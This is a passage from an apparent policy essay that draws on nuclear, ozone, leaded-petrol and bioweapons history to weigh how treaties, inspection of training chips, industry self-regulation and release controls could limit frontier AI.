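Inspection can support an agreement to limit AI as long as frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips and governments can tolerate what inspectors would learn. If developers could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, inspectors would face the same problem that has prevented effective verification of the biological weapons ban. Even while training needs specialised chips, monitoring it would not show how companies use the finished models, so inspectors would need other evidence for that.

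A crisis can lead to a rule if someone has a workable proposal ready and the people in power want it. After Hiroshima, the United States had a detailed plan within eight months, but Stalin did not want it. Australia had a government willing to act and a review that could quickly give it recommendations. American legislators now have plenty of drafts, but not yet enough votes to override a veto.

Trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty would help spread an AI agreement only if the United States and China had already joined, because either country might value a lead in AI more than the trade it would lose by staying out.

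Industry bodies can supply expertise that governments lack, but only under a law that makes membership compulsory and gives a public agency the final say. FINRA operates under such a law, but the AI companies' planned authority has neither feature, and the White House Accord is also voluntary.

Waiting for more evidence makes sense if someone is collecting it and the activity can still be stopped. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so regulators could learn from a trial period. Once the model's weights are public, its use can no longer be stopped.

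### Lessons that do not hold

The planners of 1946 could plan a monopoly around uranium, but AI has no equivalent material. Compute comes closest, but ordinary businesses need it too, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Limits on the largest clusters may be worth having, but they would not create the kind of monopoly planned in 1946.

Several of the earlier rules also worked even though they came very late. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell soon after refiners removed lead from petrol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Those harms depended on continued production, so ending production eventually reduced them. But a dangerous model that its developer has published or someone has stolen does not wear out, and people can go on copying it after the developer stops, so a rule that came after its release or theft could only prevent further models.

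Governments also cannot count on having decades to build up a system of checks for AI, though they had that long for test-ban monitoring and nuclear safeguards. Nuclear weapons depended on the same few materials and left the same traces throughout that time. The AI models and training methods that monitors design their checks for may be out of date within a year or two.
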